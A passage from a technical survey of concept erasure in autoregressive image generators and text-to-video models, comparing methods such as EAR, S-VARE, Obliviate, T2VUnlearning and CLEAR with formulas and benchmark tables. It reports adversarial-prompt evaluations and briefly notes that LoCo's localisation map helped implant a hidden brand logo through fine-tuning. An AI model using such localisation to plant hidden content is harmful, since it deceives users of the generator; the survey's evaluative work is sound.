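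Visual autoregressive (VAR) models predict a whole grid of tokens at a time. The first grid is very coarse, and each finer grid corrects the enlarged sum of the earlier ones. If the coarse grid gives a region the value 4, the next might add 1 on the left and subtract 1 on the right, giving 5 and 3. Infinity, the VAR model used in most erasure experiments, represents each token as a string of bits and predicts every bit separately, so 16 predictions can select any of 65,536 tokens. Infinity also has separate cross-attention layers for the prompt, which next-token models lack.

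### Why copying ESD directly fails

A diffusion model makes both of ESD's predictions for the same noisy latent, so they differ only because of the prompt. An autoregressive model has no such latent. If it generates one image for "nudity" and another for the empty prompt, the two token sequences soon diverge. By the 500th token, one may be depicting a shoulder and the other a tree, so the difference between the model's predictions has little to do with nudity. When Shakibania and colleagues trained Liquid on such mismatched predictions to erase the Coca-Cola logo, its images became incoherent well before the logo disappeared.

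Errors also build up because each token depends on all the earlier ones. In a VAR model, a mistake in a coarse grid affects every finer grid. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that matching the edited model to a neutral prompt separately at each scale made the model's images collapse.

Most tokens have nothing to do with the concept. If a logo covers 50 of an image's 1,024 tokens, a training step on a randomly chosen token will miss the logo about 95% of the time. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried ESD on randomly chosen tokens in Janus-Pro. Parts of the images collapsed, and prompts containing "naked" still produced nudity after "nudity" was erased.

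### EAR: training on windows of tokens

EAR avoids updates on single tokens. It also replaces the empty prompt with a specific alternative:

1. Language models write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a hill with a church and the same hill with a barn. A classifier checks the resulting images and discards pairs in which the first lacks the concept or the second contains it.
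2. The frozen model makes its predictions for the replacement prompt, and the edited model makes its own for the prompt with the concept.
3. Training adds up the differences over a window of neighboring tokens before it changes the weights.
4. If the total for a window is below a threshold of 0.05, training skips that window.

Swapping the church for a barn hardly affects a window of sky, so its loss might be 0.02. A window containing the steeple might have a loss of 0.9, and only this window would change the weights.

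The paper's formulas for the target are inconsistent. The general objective moves the prediction past the replacement and away from the concept, as ESD would, while the window loss only moves it towards the replacement.

Fan and colleagues tested EAR on the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. A classifier recognised every church and Van Gogh imitation from the original model, but only 11% of the churches and 8% of the imitations after erasure. FID rose from 25.37 to 29.63 for churches and 32.33 for Van Gogh. Nudity was harder to erase. Of 1,539 prompts, many of them indirect or metaphorical, 888 produced nudity before erasure and 382 after it. FID nearly doubled to 50.42, an increase that Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe as moderate.

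The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style. Concepts that cover more of the image may need longer windows, although Van Gogh's style covers the whole image and did best with the shortest one.

Janus-Pro generates nearly the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, for many unusual prompts, both before and after erasure. One such prompt, "pure eroguro!", produces explicit images in Stable Diffusion. A nudity detector classifies the silhouette as safe, although Janus-Pro has probably just failed to interpret the prompt. Attack prompts written for diffusion models may therefore make autoregressive models look safer than they are.

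### VCE: preferring the safe image

*VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) trains LlamaGen, another next-token model, on pairs of complete images. LlamaGen first generates a picture of the concept. A multimodal language model then describes everything in the picture except the concept, and LlamaGen generates a second picture from that description. Preference training with DPO teaches LlamaGen to favor the second picture.

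An autoregressive model can calculate an image's exact log-probability by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. But over a long sequence, small changes to each token's log-probability can change the sum a lot. If an update raises the log-probability of each of 1,000 tokens by 0.01, the sum rises by 10. Training collapsed with ordinary DPO, which uses this sum, and averaging over the tokens instead stabilised it. VCE also deletes random words from the prompts so that the model relies less on exact wording.

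VCE cut nudity detections on I2P from 269 to 46. CRE, a runtime method designed for diffusion models, cut them to 47, which weakens the claim that such methods don't carry over to token-by-token models. However, CRE left 34 detections of exposed female breasts, compared with 5 for VCE. CRE also failed on objects, with a classifier still recognising automobiles in 96% of images after attempts to erase them, compared with 5% for VCE. VCE's damage to other objects depended on which object it erased. Recognition of the four other classes stayed at 97% after it erased automobiles but was only 64% after it erased dogs.

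### VARE and S-VARE: shared coarse grids

VARE, the framework of Zhong and colleagues, solves the problem of diverging images in VAR models. The frozen model first generates an image from a neutral prompt $c$. Both models then predict each grid $r_i$ from the coarser grids $r_{<i}$ of that one image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|p_{\text{edited}}(r_i \mid r_{<i}, c^*) - p_{\text{frozen}}(r_i \mid r_{<i}, c)\|^2.$$

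Here $c^*$ is the prompt that includes the concept. The edited model's own predictions never feed into the next scale during training, so its errors can't build up. Zhong and colleagues also tried taking the coarser grids from an image that contains the concept. This reduced the collapse but still produced distorted images, because the grids differed too much from the neutral target.

S-VARE replaces the squared difference with a filtered cross-entropy loss, which suits Infinity's bits better. For each bit, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the edited model gives to the correct value. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, so a higher loss means the model gives the wrong value a higher probability. S-VARE trains on a token only if more than 25% of its bits are wrong. It would skip a 16-bit token with three wrong bits (19%) but train on one with five (31%). Infinity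 can tolerate small errors because its original training deliberately included up to 30% wrong bits.

A preservation loss keeps the edited model's predictions for the neutral prompt close to the frozen model's. In a test that erased churches, the filtered loss reduced the share of images with a recognisable church from 9.8% to 4.1% and raised recognition of other objects from 68.9% to 73.5%. Adding the preservation loss raised recognition of other objects to 75.7%. The filter seems to matter little, since lowering its limit from 25% to 0 changed the nudity rate on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts only from 7.4% to 7.2% and FID from 32.8 to 33.6.

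The comparison with older methods used the 2-billion-parameter version of Infinity. The CLIP scores are for ordinary captions after nudity erasure.

| Method on Infinity | Nudity detections | CLIP score | Church recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 158 | 31.7 | 94.2 | 76.0 |
| UCE | 122 | 26.4 | 92.8 | 71.2 |
| ESD-x | 26 | 29.9 | 3.8 | 58.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 20 | 28.8 | 8.2 | 66.2 |
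| S-VARE | 5 | 31.3 | 4.4 | 75.7 |

All the older methods ran inside VARE, so the table compares only their losses. ESD-x and Concept Ablation removed more than 80% of nudity once they had matching grids, which suggests that the main obstacle was the choice of images more than the loss functions. However, they damaged other objects much more than S-VARE did.

S-VARE also lowered the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's prompts from 75.9% to 7.4% and of MMA's from 21.7% to 3.5%. Both sets of prompts come from attacks on diffusion models, and Zhong and colleagues knew of no attack benchmark for VAR models.

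Some methods that edit attention values also work on VAR models, because these models can have cross-attention. Zhou and colleagues applied Uni-AdaVD to Switti-AR, another next-scale model, and reduced its nudity count from 86 to 31, while UCE reduced it to 48. Uni-AdaVD also changed ordinary images less, with an FID of 36.39 against UCE's 42.42.

### Obliviate: negative guidance on a shared sequence

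Obliviate, the method in *OBLIVIATE*, brings a shared image to next-token models, but it uses an image that contains the concept:

1. The frozen model generates a complete token sequence from the concept's prompt.
2. The frozen model processes this sequence twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and predicts every token from the ones before it.
3. The two sets of logits combine into a negative-guidance target for each position.
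4. The edited model processes the same sequence with the concept's prompt, and training moves its probabilities towards the target.

The target has the same form as ESD's, with logits $z$ in place of noise predictions:

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{none}} - \eta\,(z_{\text{concept}} - z_{\text{none}}).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the first one continues the unwanted concept. The logits are (1, 1, 0) without the prompt and (3, 1, 0) with it. At a strength $\eta$ of 1, the target is (1, 1, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 0). Softmax turns the logits with the prompt into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the target into 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The first token becomes much less likely, while the other two keep their ratio. Where the prompt doesn't change the logits, the target equals the original prediction, so training on that position barely changes the weights.

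Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over all $N$ positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_{\text{target}}^{(k)}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}^{(k)}(v)}{p_{\text{edited}}^{(k)}(v)}.$$

The inner sum runs over every entry $v$ in the visual vocabulary. In the example it starts at about 1.4 and would reach 0 if the edited model matched the target. Cross-entropy on a single target token would instead push the second token's probability towards 1 and the third's towards 0, although both are harmless. Many image tokens are nearly interchangeable, so forcing one choice does needless damage. When used to erase nudity from Liquid, cross-entropy gave an FID of 23.24, compared with 15.41 for KL divergence and 14.24 for the unedited model. Both losses removed nudity to a similar degree.

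Erasure is also faster when the model trains on whole token sequences, much as EraseFlow trains on whole sampling runs in flow models. In Liquid, training on full sequences removed the Coca-Cola logo within 20 steps, while updates on isolated tokens had not removed it after 40. The transformer can process all positions of a finished sequence in parallel, so one image can supply thousands of training signals.

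### Obliviate's results and its case against EAR

The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. T2I-RiskyPrompt is a set of risky prompts that people have checked.

| Model and method | T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, unedited | 45.82 | 17.83 | 91.58 | 14.24 |
| Liquid, negative prompt | 17.67 | 7.73 | 35.79 | 16.24 |
| Liquid, Obliviate | 3.73 | 5.26 | 3.15 | 15.41 |
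| Emu3-Gen, unedited | 45.91 | 7.73 | 82.10 | 12.14 |
| Emu3-Gen, Obliviate | 4.97 | 1.18 | 11.57 | 15.33 |
| Janus-Pro, unedited | 62.08 | 14.39 | 55.79 | 12.39 |
| Janus-Pro, EAR | 28.33 | 6.02 | 11.58 | 31.63 |
| Janus-Pro, Obliviate | 18.11 | 5.15 | 1.05 | 12.31 |

The most striking drop is on Liquid, from 91.58% to 3.15%. However, the Ring-A-Bell percentages correspond to only 95 prompts, so 3.15% is three images. The prompts also predate the edit, and Shakibania and colleagues leave testing attacks that adapt to Obliviate for future work.

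The Obliviate paper criticises EAR for updating the weights one window at a time, for needing a new dataset for every concept, and for comparing predictions that follow different partial images. The results for EAR's released model support this criticism mainly on image quality. The model removed nearly as much nudity as Obliviate on I2P and slightly more on MMA's prompts, but its FID was more than twice the original model's. The versions of EAR trained for the Obliviate paper reduced gore only from 94.74% to 88.06%, and the Coca-Cola logo only from 87.77% to 85.61%.

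They object that VARE works only for next-scale prediction, while most models that handle text and images in one network predict one token at a time. VARE doesn't have EAR's problem with mismatched images because it gives both models the same coarse grids.

Obliviate reduced the Coca-Cola logo to 5.22% of images on Liquid, 4.14% on Emu3-Gen and 0.18% on Janus-Pro. Gore was much more persistent and remained in 39.06%, 56.78% and 77.83% of images, respectively. The prompt that defines the concept also matters. On Emu3-Gen, a detailed description of nudity left it in an average of 4.76% of images across four benchmarks, compared with 27.78% for a simple description. The simple prompt worked better for the logo, which remained in 4.14% of images with "Coca-Cola logo" and 91.19% with a long description of white lettering on a red background.

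Obliviate becomes less effective when it erases more than two concepts at once. Shakibania and colleagues trained a separate LoRA to erase each of five objects from Janus-Pro, then merged them. With two objects erased, a classifier detected neither, but the average detection rate rose to 12.20% with three, 25.05% with four and 47.56% with five. Erasing even one object lowered the model's score on GenEval, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts, from 79.38 to 75.76. Janus-Pro and Liquid also interpret images, and these tests don't measure whether they still recognise an erased concept.

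### Where a concept sits in a VAR model

EAR's threshold and S-VARE's filter are both meant to confine training to the relevant tokens. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LoCo, a method that finds where the concept enters the model before training starts. For each combination of layer, scale and image position, LoCo measures how much information flows in from the concept's words through cross-attention. If a position gives "Batman" 0.6 of its attention and that word's value vector has a length of 5, the score is 0.6 × 5 = 3. LoCo averages the scores over many prompts and selects the highest-scoring 5% of these locations.

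Jiang and colleagues tested whether these places matter by replacing the prompt with a neutral one at selected places in Infinity and leaving it unchanged elsewhere. They then scored how well the images matched the concept and the background.

| Where the neutral prompt applies | CLIP score, concept | CLIP score, background |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
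| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The selected places were also stable, overlapping on average by 89.6% across random seeds and 83.7% across prompts for the same concept, but by only 4.4% between different concepts. About 95% of the concept's signal passed through the first two scales, before the image had any fine detail. This fits the finding that the first sampling steps in flow models shape the outcome most.

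An edit still has to target more than specific scales. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Infinity only at selected scales, 159 of 211 nudity detections on I2P remained and FID rose from 29.32 to 48.24. Selecting by layer left 96 detections, and selecting by layer, scale and position left 75.

| Method on Infinity | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
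| Unedited | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| EAR | 163 | 94.99 | 25.72 |
| S-VARE | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 |
| LoCo, fine-tuned | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |
| LoCo, neutral prompt at runtime | 55 | 52.42 | 28.03 |
| CAT | 25 | 170.73 | 13.09 |

CAT, from *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026), steers activations in the second half of the network, because steering early layers ruined the images. In the LoCo experiments, it often produced generic clothed figures regardless of the prompt. EAR's poor result is also partly excusable, because its developers designed it for next-token models.

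LoCo's quality is only slightly better than S-VARE's, but fine-tuning took 6 minutes instead of 35 and used 40 GB of memory instead of 65. As with Z-Erase's gate, a developer can't simply merge the LoRA into the weights, because the LoRA has to act only at the selected positions. The paper gives a mask that restricts the LoRA to those positions when adding new subjects to a model, but doesn't explain how the mask applies to a published erasure.

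LoCo also reduced nudity detections on HunyuanImage-3.0 from 652 to 112, while S-VARE reduced them to 151. That result is hard to interpret because the paper treats HunyuanImage-3.0 as a next-scale model, while *Z-Erase* groups it with single-stream diffusion transformers.

The same map can help an attacker add a concept. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on images, 10% of which contained a hidden brand logo. The logo appeared in 4.2% of new images after ordinary fine-tuning, and in 51.5% when they fine-tuned only the places that LoCo selected.

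## How are concepts erased from text-to-video generators?

Researchers have erased concepts from video generators by editing the text encoder, correcting the sampling process or training the video network. ESD's negative-guidance target works on current video transformers, but it removes much more of the concept when training uses the long, detailed prompts these models normally receive. The strongest methods remove most nudity and most instances of common objects. The damage to picture quality and other concepts varies widely.

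### What changes with video

A text-to-video model denoises a stack of latent grids ordered in time, instead of a single grid. A transformer turns patches from the whole stack into tokens, so a clip of 13 latent frames, each with 30 by 45 patches, becomes 17,550 video tokens.

Older generators such as AnimateDiff and LaVie add motion layers to an image U-Net. *T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo as diffusion transformers that drop cross-attention. Their joint attention covers the prompt and the whole clip, so a patch can draw on any word and any patch in any frame. HunyuanVideo has both dual-stream and single-stream blocks, like Flux. Open-Sora 2.0 and Wan2.2 are also diffusion transformers and use T5 as a text encoder.

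A frame can pick up a concept from other frames as well as from the prompt, which is one reason an erased concept can return partway through a clip.

Most tests run an image detector on each frame and report the share of frames that contain the concept. If every clip shows nudity in 5 of its 49 frames, the reported rate is only about 10%. To measure video quality, many groups use VBench, a set of automatic scores for things such as whether requested objects appear, whether the subject stays consistent and how much motion there is.

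### Reusing an image model's text encoder

Liu and Tan (2025), in *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models*, avoided training on video altogether. LaVie has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they edited the encoder in the image model and moved it to the video model:

1. Stable Diffusion generates four images of the concept.
2. Training changes only the text encoder, in the direction that makes the denoising error on these images larger.
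3. After five passes over the images, the edited encoder replaces the original one in LaVie.

The edit takes about 100 seconds on a consumer graphics card. In the example videos, Snoopy becomes the shadow of a wolf, and a butterfly flies through the frame without the Eiffel Tower behind it. But erasing the Eiffel Tower also turned Tokyo Tower into an ordinary building in "a cat climbing on Tokyo Tower". A polar bear playing drums in Times Square was unaffected. Liu and Tan report no detection rates, so the method's reliability is unknown. They say it can't erase movements such as a dance routine, which still images don't capture well.

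### Changing the prompt and the sampling

SAFREE needs no training and works on both images and videos. It finds prompt tokens whose vectors lie close to the unwanted concept and projects those vectors away from it. On HunyuanVideo, Ye and colleagues found that it reduced the share of frames with nudity from 78.1% to 48.4%. It also lowered VBench's object score from 88.6 to 48.5, partly because it sometimes produced people instead of the objects named in the prompt.

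Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, combine a more selective change to the prompt with a change to the guidance:

1. VideoEraser averages the prompt's token vectors, then repeats this with each token masked in turn. If masking a token moves the average clearly away from the concept, that token is a trigger.
2. It removes the concept's direction from the trigger tokens and projects what is left onto the direction of the whole prompt.
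3. At each sampling step, it subtracts the concept's influence from the guided prediction:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{none}} + w\,[(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}) - \mu\,(\epsilon_{\text{concept}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})].$$

Suppose the prediction is 0.2 without text, 0.9 with the user's prompt and 1.0 with the concept. At a guidance scale $w$ of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.7 = 5.45. With $\mu$ at 1, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.55.

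In the published formula, the strength $\mu$ is proportional to the distance between the prompt's prediction and the concept's, averaged over all frames, so every frame gets the same correction. If the two predictions were identical, $\mu$ would be zero and there would be no correction when it is most needed, contrary to the robustness that Xu and colleagues claim for this step. In practice, the guidance still accounts for most of the erasure. In one test, detection of the target fell from 73.9% to 48.4% with the prompt change alone, to 11.9% with the guidance alone and to 3.9% with both.

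The main tests used AnimateDiff, a U-Net model. A classifier's average score for ten erased objects fell from 77.4% to 3.5%, compared with 45.0% for SAFREE. Its score for other objects fell from 71.8% to 60.1%. Recognition of erased celebrities fell from 59.6% to 5.0%. Artistic styles were harder to erase, and GPT-4o identified the erased artist in 55% of cases, down from 93%. Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts succeeded 26% to 35% of the time, down from more than 92%.

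VideoEraser takes 1.4 times the usual computing time and may also reduce movement in the generated videos. When Fan and colleagues ran it on Open-Sora, VBench's measure of how many clips show real motion fell from 57.6 to 19.4. The score for smooth motion rose slightly, because nearly still clips have little motion that could look jerky.

### Training with detailed prompts: T2VUnlearning

T2VUnlearning trains small adapters, which are extra layers after each attention layer, with ESD's negative-guidance target. The target keeps its form in both CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, although they predict different quantities. HunyuanVideo uses flow matching, like Flux. CogVideoX mixes a clean latent $x$ and noise $\epsilon$ as $x_t = \alpha x + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\alpha^2 + \sigma^2 = 1$, and predicts $v = \alpha\epsilon - \sigma x$. Eliminating $x$ gives

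$$v = \frac{\epsilon - \sigma x_t}{\alpha}.$$

Two velocity predictions for the same noisy latent share the term with $x_t$, so they differ by the difference in predicted noise divided by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, a noise difference of 0.8 becomes a velocity difference of 1.0. Changing the sign of the noise difference also changes the sign of the velocity difference.

Ye and colleagues found that when they erased "beagle dog" using only that name as the training prompt, the model still generated a beagle for "a beagle dog running on a grassy lawn". Video models normally receive prompts that a language model has expanded with such details. T2VUnlearning therefore uses an uncensored version of Llama 3 to write detailed prompts, then generates its training latents from them.

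Training on the lawn as well as the dog could erase both, so two further losses limit the damage. One takes the attention from video tokens to the concept's words, turns it into a mask and penalises any change that the adapters make outside it. The other keeps the model's predictions for a related concept, such as "person" when the target is nudity. Ye and colleagues use the second loss only on HunyuanVideo, which forgets related concepts more easily. They removed one component at a time on that model:

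| Version of T2VUnlearning | Frames with nudity (%) | Object score | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited HunyuanVideo | 78.08 | 88.57 | 95.53 |
| Full method | 12.73 | 87.00 | 94.70 |
| Without detailed prompts | 50.69 | 86.23 | 94.66 |
| Without the mask | 0.45 | 81.84 | 93.97 |
| Without the related concept | 8.37 | 68.37 | 93.47 |

The detailed prompts account for most of the removal. Both protective losses leave more nudity behind, and the related concept prevents much more damage than the mask does.

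On CogVideoX-2B, the same method cut the share of frames with nudity from 57.1% to 19.7%. In the test on ten objects, a classifier recognised the erased object in 7.6% of frames, down from 78.4%, but recognition of the other nine also fell from 78.4% to 54.0%. On HunyuanVideo, facial similarity to the erased person fell from 0.41 to 0.17, while the similarity score for other people stayed at 0.38. Erasing one concept takes two to four hours on an older data-centre GPU.

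### EraseAnything++ on Open-Sora

EraseAnything++ applies its image losses to the clip's first frame, called the anchor, and then extends each loss to all frames. For example, it averages the attention penalty over the whole clip. Fan and colleagues chose the first frame because they regard it as "causally upstream" of the rest. That is doubtful in a model that denoises all frames together, since attention can also carry information from later frames to the first.

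Their own results suggest the choice matters little once training covers the whole clip. After erasure, nudity remained in 18.0% of frames when it was visible in the first frame of the unedited video, and in 15.7% when it first appeared later.

Across all the detailed nudity prompts, Open-Sora's nudity rate fell from 58.6% to 17.3%, while its object score fell only from 90.5 to 89.4 and its motion score from 57.6 to 55.8. Raising the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced the nudity rate further, to 14.3%, but lowered the motion score to 48.7.

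The paper's comparison with T2VUnlearning is unusable. The nudity rates it lists for T2VUnlearning on Open-Sora are identical to those Ye and colleagues reported for CogVideoX-2B. In the object test, even the figures for unedited Open-Sora are identical to theirs for unedited CogVideoX-2B.

### CleanVideo and a shared test

A concept takes shape gradually during sampling and occupies different places in different frames. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, therefore insert small modules into the transformer that decide how strongly to intervene on each token at each step. A module compares a few coordinates of the token's activation with values that it has learned for a harmless replacement, such as "clothed" for "naked", and moves them part of the way. The fraction is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

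$$g = g_{\text{visual}} \times g_{\text{time}} \times g_{\text{text}}.$$

Suppose a coordinate is 4 and its replacement is 1. If all three numbers are 0.9, $g$ is about 0.73 and the coordinate moves to about 1.8. If the prompt seems harmless, so that the text number is 0.1 while the other two stay at 0.9, $g$ is about 0.08 and the coordinate moves only to about 3.8.

The mathematical argument for CleanVideo assumes that text enters the model only through cross-attention, which isn't true of CogVideoX or HunyuanVideo. Liao and colleagues present the argument as an idealised motivation, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments. The experiments also compare several video methods on the same models and prompts, which is rare. The table gives nudity rates in percent. SafeSora is a set of prompts for unsafe videos.

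| Method | SafeSora, CogVideoX-2B | SafeSora, HunyuanVideo | Ring-A-Bell, CogVideoX-2B | Ring-A-Bell, HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.3 | 26.8 | 32.7 | 61.6 |
| Negative prompt | 22.7 | 24.6 | 29.7 | 58.4 |
| SAFREE | 17.1 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 55.3 |
| VideoEraser | 10.8 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.5 | 17.8 | 5.8 | 37.3 |
| CleanVideo | 1.7 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 7.9 |

Among the older methods, T2VUnlearning does best on CogVideoX-2B and VideoEraser is slightly ahead on HunyuanVideo. T2VUnlearning did better on HunyuanVideo in its developers' own test, where it cut the Ring-A-Bell rate from 69.9% to 20.7%. Liao and colleagues report a rate for videos and Ye and colleagues report a rate for frames, so the two groups may have counted differently.

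In object-erasure tests on CogVideoX-2B, the target still appeared in 1.4% of frames with CleanVideo, 4.4% with T2VUnlearning and 9.0% with VideoEraser. Recognition of other objects fell from 73.7% in the unedited model to 71.6%, 66.9% and 60.1%, respectively. Removal looks less complete when counted by clip, since 8% to 17% of CleanVideo's clips across the three models tested still showed the erased object in at least one frame.

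After nudity erasure, the VBench image quality score fell from 0.61 to 0.58, but flicker was unchanged. Generation takes about 9% longer. The paper's attacks leave the modules in place, so they don't test the usual weakness of runtime corrections, which is that someone can remove them.

### CLEAR: does each concept have its own depth?

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) argues that a concept is easiest to separate from others at a particular depth in the network and should be erased there. Its method, CLEAR, searches for this depth and then removes the concept with a sparse autoencoder. The paper refers to depth in video diffusion transformers, but the blocks CLEAR searches are in the T5 text encoder.

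The search has to choose one of 24 blocks, and training can't make gradual adjustments to a choice like that. CLEAR therefore begins with a weighted mixture of all blocks and slowly turns it into a single choice:

1. A language model writes pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as a stunt performer over a desert with and without a parachute.
2. Each block gets a preference $\alpha_k$. CLEAR turns the preferences into weights with random noise $g_k$ and a temperature $\tau$:

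$$p_k = \frac{\exp((\log\alpha_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log\alpha_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

3. One sparse autoencoder, shared by all blocks, learns to rebuild the activations of the blocks with the largest weights.
4. Features that are active on the prompts without the concept count as shared, and the others count as specific to the concept. The preferences then shift towards blocks with a low value of $\log(1 + S_{\text{shared}}/S_{\text{specific}})$, where each $S$ is the total activation of one group.
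5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat while the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1.

Without noise, two blocks with preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 have weights of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the first block's weight to 98%. A block with a shared activation of 6 and a specific activation of 2 has a loss of 1.39. A block with a shared activation of 3 and a specific activation of 6 has a loss of 0.41, so its preference increases. The whole procedure takes about two hours per concept on one GPU. During generation, CLEAR decodes the concept's features at the chosen block and subtracts ten times the result from the activation.

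The search chose block 6 for parachutes, block 2 for springer dogs and block 18 for nudity. Xie and colleagues also tested every fourth block by hand. Of these, block 8 worked best for parachutes, leaving them in 15.8% of frames, compared with 18.4% for block 6. Block 12 worked best for dogs, leaving them in none of the frames, compared with 4.8% for block 2.

A block-by-block test of nudity on Wan2.2-5B raises further doubts about whether a single depth is best. In the table, probe error is how often a simple classifier fails to distinguish prompts with nudity from those without it, and consistency is how well the video matches the original prompt.

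| T5 block edited | Probe error (%) | Frames with nudity (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3 | 23.12 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 10.22 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 4.97 |
| 14 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 7.38 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 32.9 | 19.31 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 13.4 | 16.45 |
| 22 | 0.5 | 28.0 | 18.48 |

Nudity is easiest to separate in the last few blocks, but editing those blocks removes the least of it. Editing earlier blocks removes nearly all of it but also loses most of the prompt's other content. Choosing a depth therefore looks more like a trade-off between removal and preservation than a search for where a concept resides. The figure for block 18 conflicts with the paper's main result of 11.1% for the same block, model and concept, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

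CLEAR still compares well with older methods. The table gives the percentage of frames that contain the target, with an average over ten objects.

| Method | Wan2.2-5B, objects | Wan2.2-5B, nudity | CogVideoX-2B, objects | CogVideoX-2B, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.8 | 67.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 |
| Negative prompt | 54.3 | 55.5 | 26.9 | 42.8 |
| SAFREE | 28.1 | 48.7 | 14.6 | 35.2 |
| T2VUnlearning | 24.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.6 |
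| CLEAR | 12.8 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 14.6 |

The test prompts come from the T2VUnlearning benchmark. T2VUnlearning left a nudity rate of 19.6% on CogVideoX-2B, close to the 19.7% its developers reported. On the same model, VideoEraser left a rate of 19.2% and removed celebrities better than CLEAR did, with an average face similarity of 0.11 compared with 0.18 for CLEAR.

In the object test, CLEAR kept Wan's image-quality score at about its original level (0.70 compared with 0.69). CLEAR lowered CogVideoX-2B's score from 0.55 to 0.47, while T2VUnlearning lowered it more, to 0.39. These scores describe how the videos look, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often the edited models still draw other objects recognisably. T2VUnlearning did worst on that measure in its own tests.

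A plain steering vector left nudity in 24.5% of Wan's frames. It preserved more of the prompt than CLEAR, with a consistency of 19.9 versus 17.5. CLEAR's strength is also hard to set. Subtracting 8 times the decoded features instead of 10 left nudity in 28.4% of frames, while subtracting 12 times the features left it in 3.2% but halved the consistency.

On Wan, CLEAR cut the share of frames showing nudity in response to Ring-A-Bell's prompts from 69.6% to 25.6%. On CogVideoX-2B the rate fell only from 31.8% to 22.2%, whereas Ye and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both found that T2VUnlearning brought a similar starting rate below 7%. Because CLEAR works entirely in the text encoder, it can also be used on image generators such as Flux, where it cut the nudity rate from 74% to 18%.

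## Why do erased concepts return within a clip, and can a motion be erased?

An erased concept can return in a few frames of a video even when it is absent from the rest. Attention between frames may rebuild it from weak traces, but researchers have not isolated that cause. FADE, a method that varies its correction over the clip, reduces the problem in its developers' tests. Erasure can also suppress motions such as kicking or running, although the evidence covers few actions and one of the main scores is unreliable.

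### One bad frame

*FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows two erased concepts returning midway through video clips. A parachute reappeared after the refusal vector, a weight edit that removes a concept's direction from a video model, had erased "parachute". An English springer, a breed of dog, reappeared after VideoEraser had erased it. Li and colleagues call this frame reactivation and attribute it to methods that suppress every frame alike.

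Averaging over frames hides how many clips show the erased concept, so Liao and colleagues also count a clip as a failure if any sampled frame shows the target. If a parachute appears in one frame of a single 50-frame clip, the frame failure rate is 2% but the clip failure rate is 100%. If one of 50 clips of that length shows a parachute in every frame and the others never do, both rates are 2%.

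FADE's developers measure the problem with a reactivation gap. If $s_f$ is the detector's confidence that frame $f$ shows the concept and the clip has $F$ frames, the gap is

$$\max_f s_f - \frac{1}{F}\sum_f s_f.$$

If the confidence is 1 in one frame out of 50 and 0 in the others, the gap is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A clip that shows the parachute in every frame has a gap of 0, so the gap means little without the average.

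The paper reports the gap only for versions of FADE, so its evidence against older methods consists of example clips. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) provides some measurements, plotting the average detection score at each frame position in CogVideoX-2B. With a negative prompt or SAFREE, the parachute flickered in and out, while T2VUnlearning kept its score near zero throughout. Nudity scores drifted up only slightly during the clip with either the negative prompt or SAFREE. With the negative prompt, the mean score was 0.26 and the standard deviation across frames was about 0.01. These curves average over many clips, so they could miss a concept that returns at a different moment in each one.

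### Can attention rebuild a concept?

Suppose erasure lowers the signal for "dog" from 1.0 to 0.1 in most frames, but only to 0.5 in a frame where the dog turns its head. A patch in the next frame might give 0.4 of its attention to the head-turn frame and 0.6 to the others. The patch then receives a signal of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, more than twice the 0.1 in most frames.

Attention can spread a trace in this way, but its output is a weighted average, which never exceeds the largest input. So other layers and later denoising steps would have to strengthen the trace, much as they normally turn a faint shape into a clear object.

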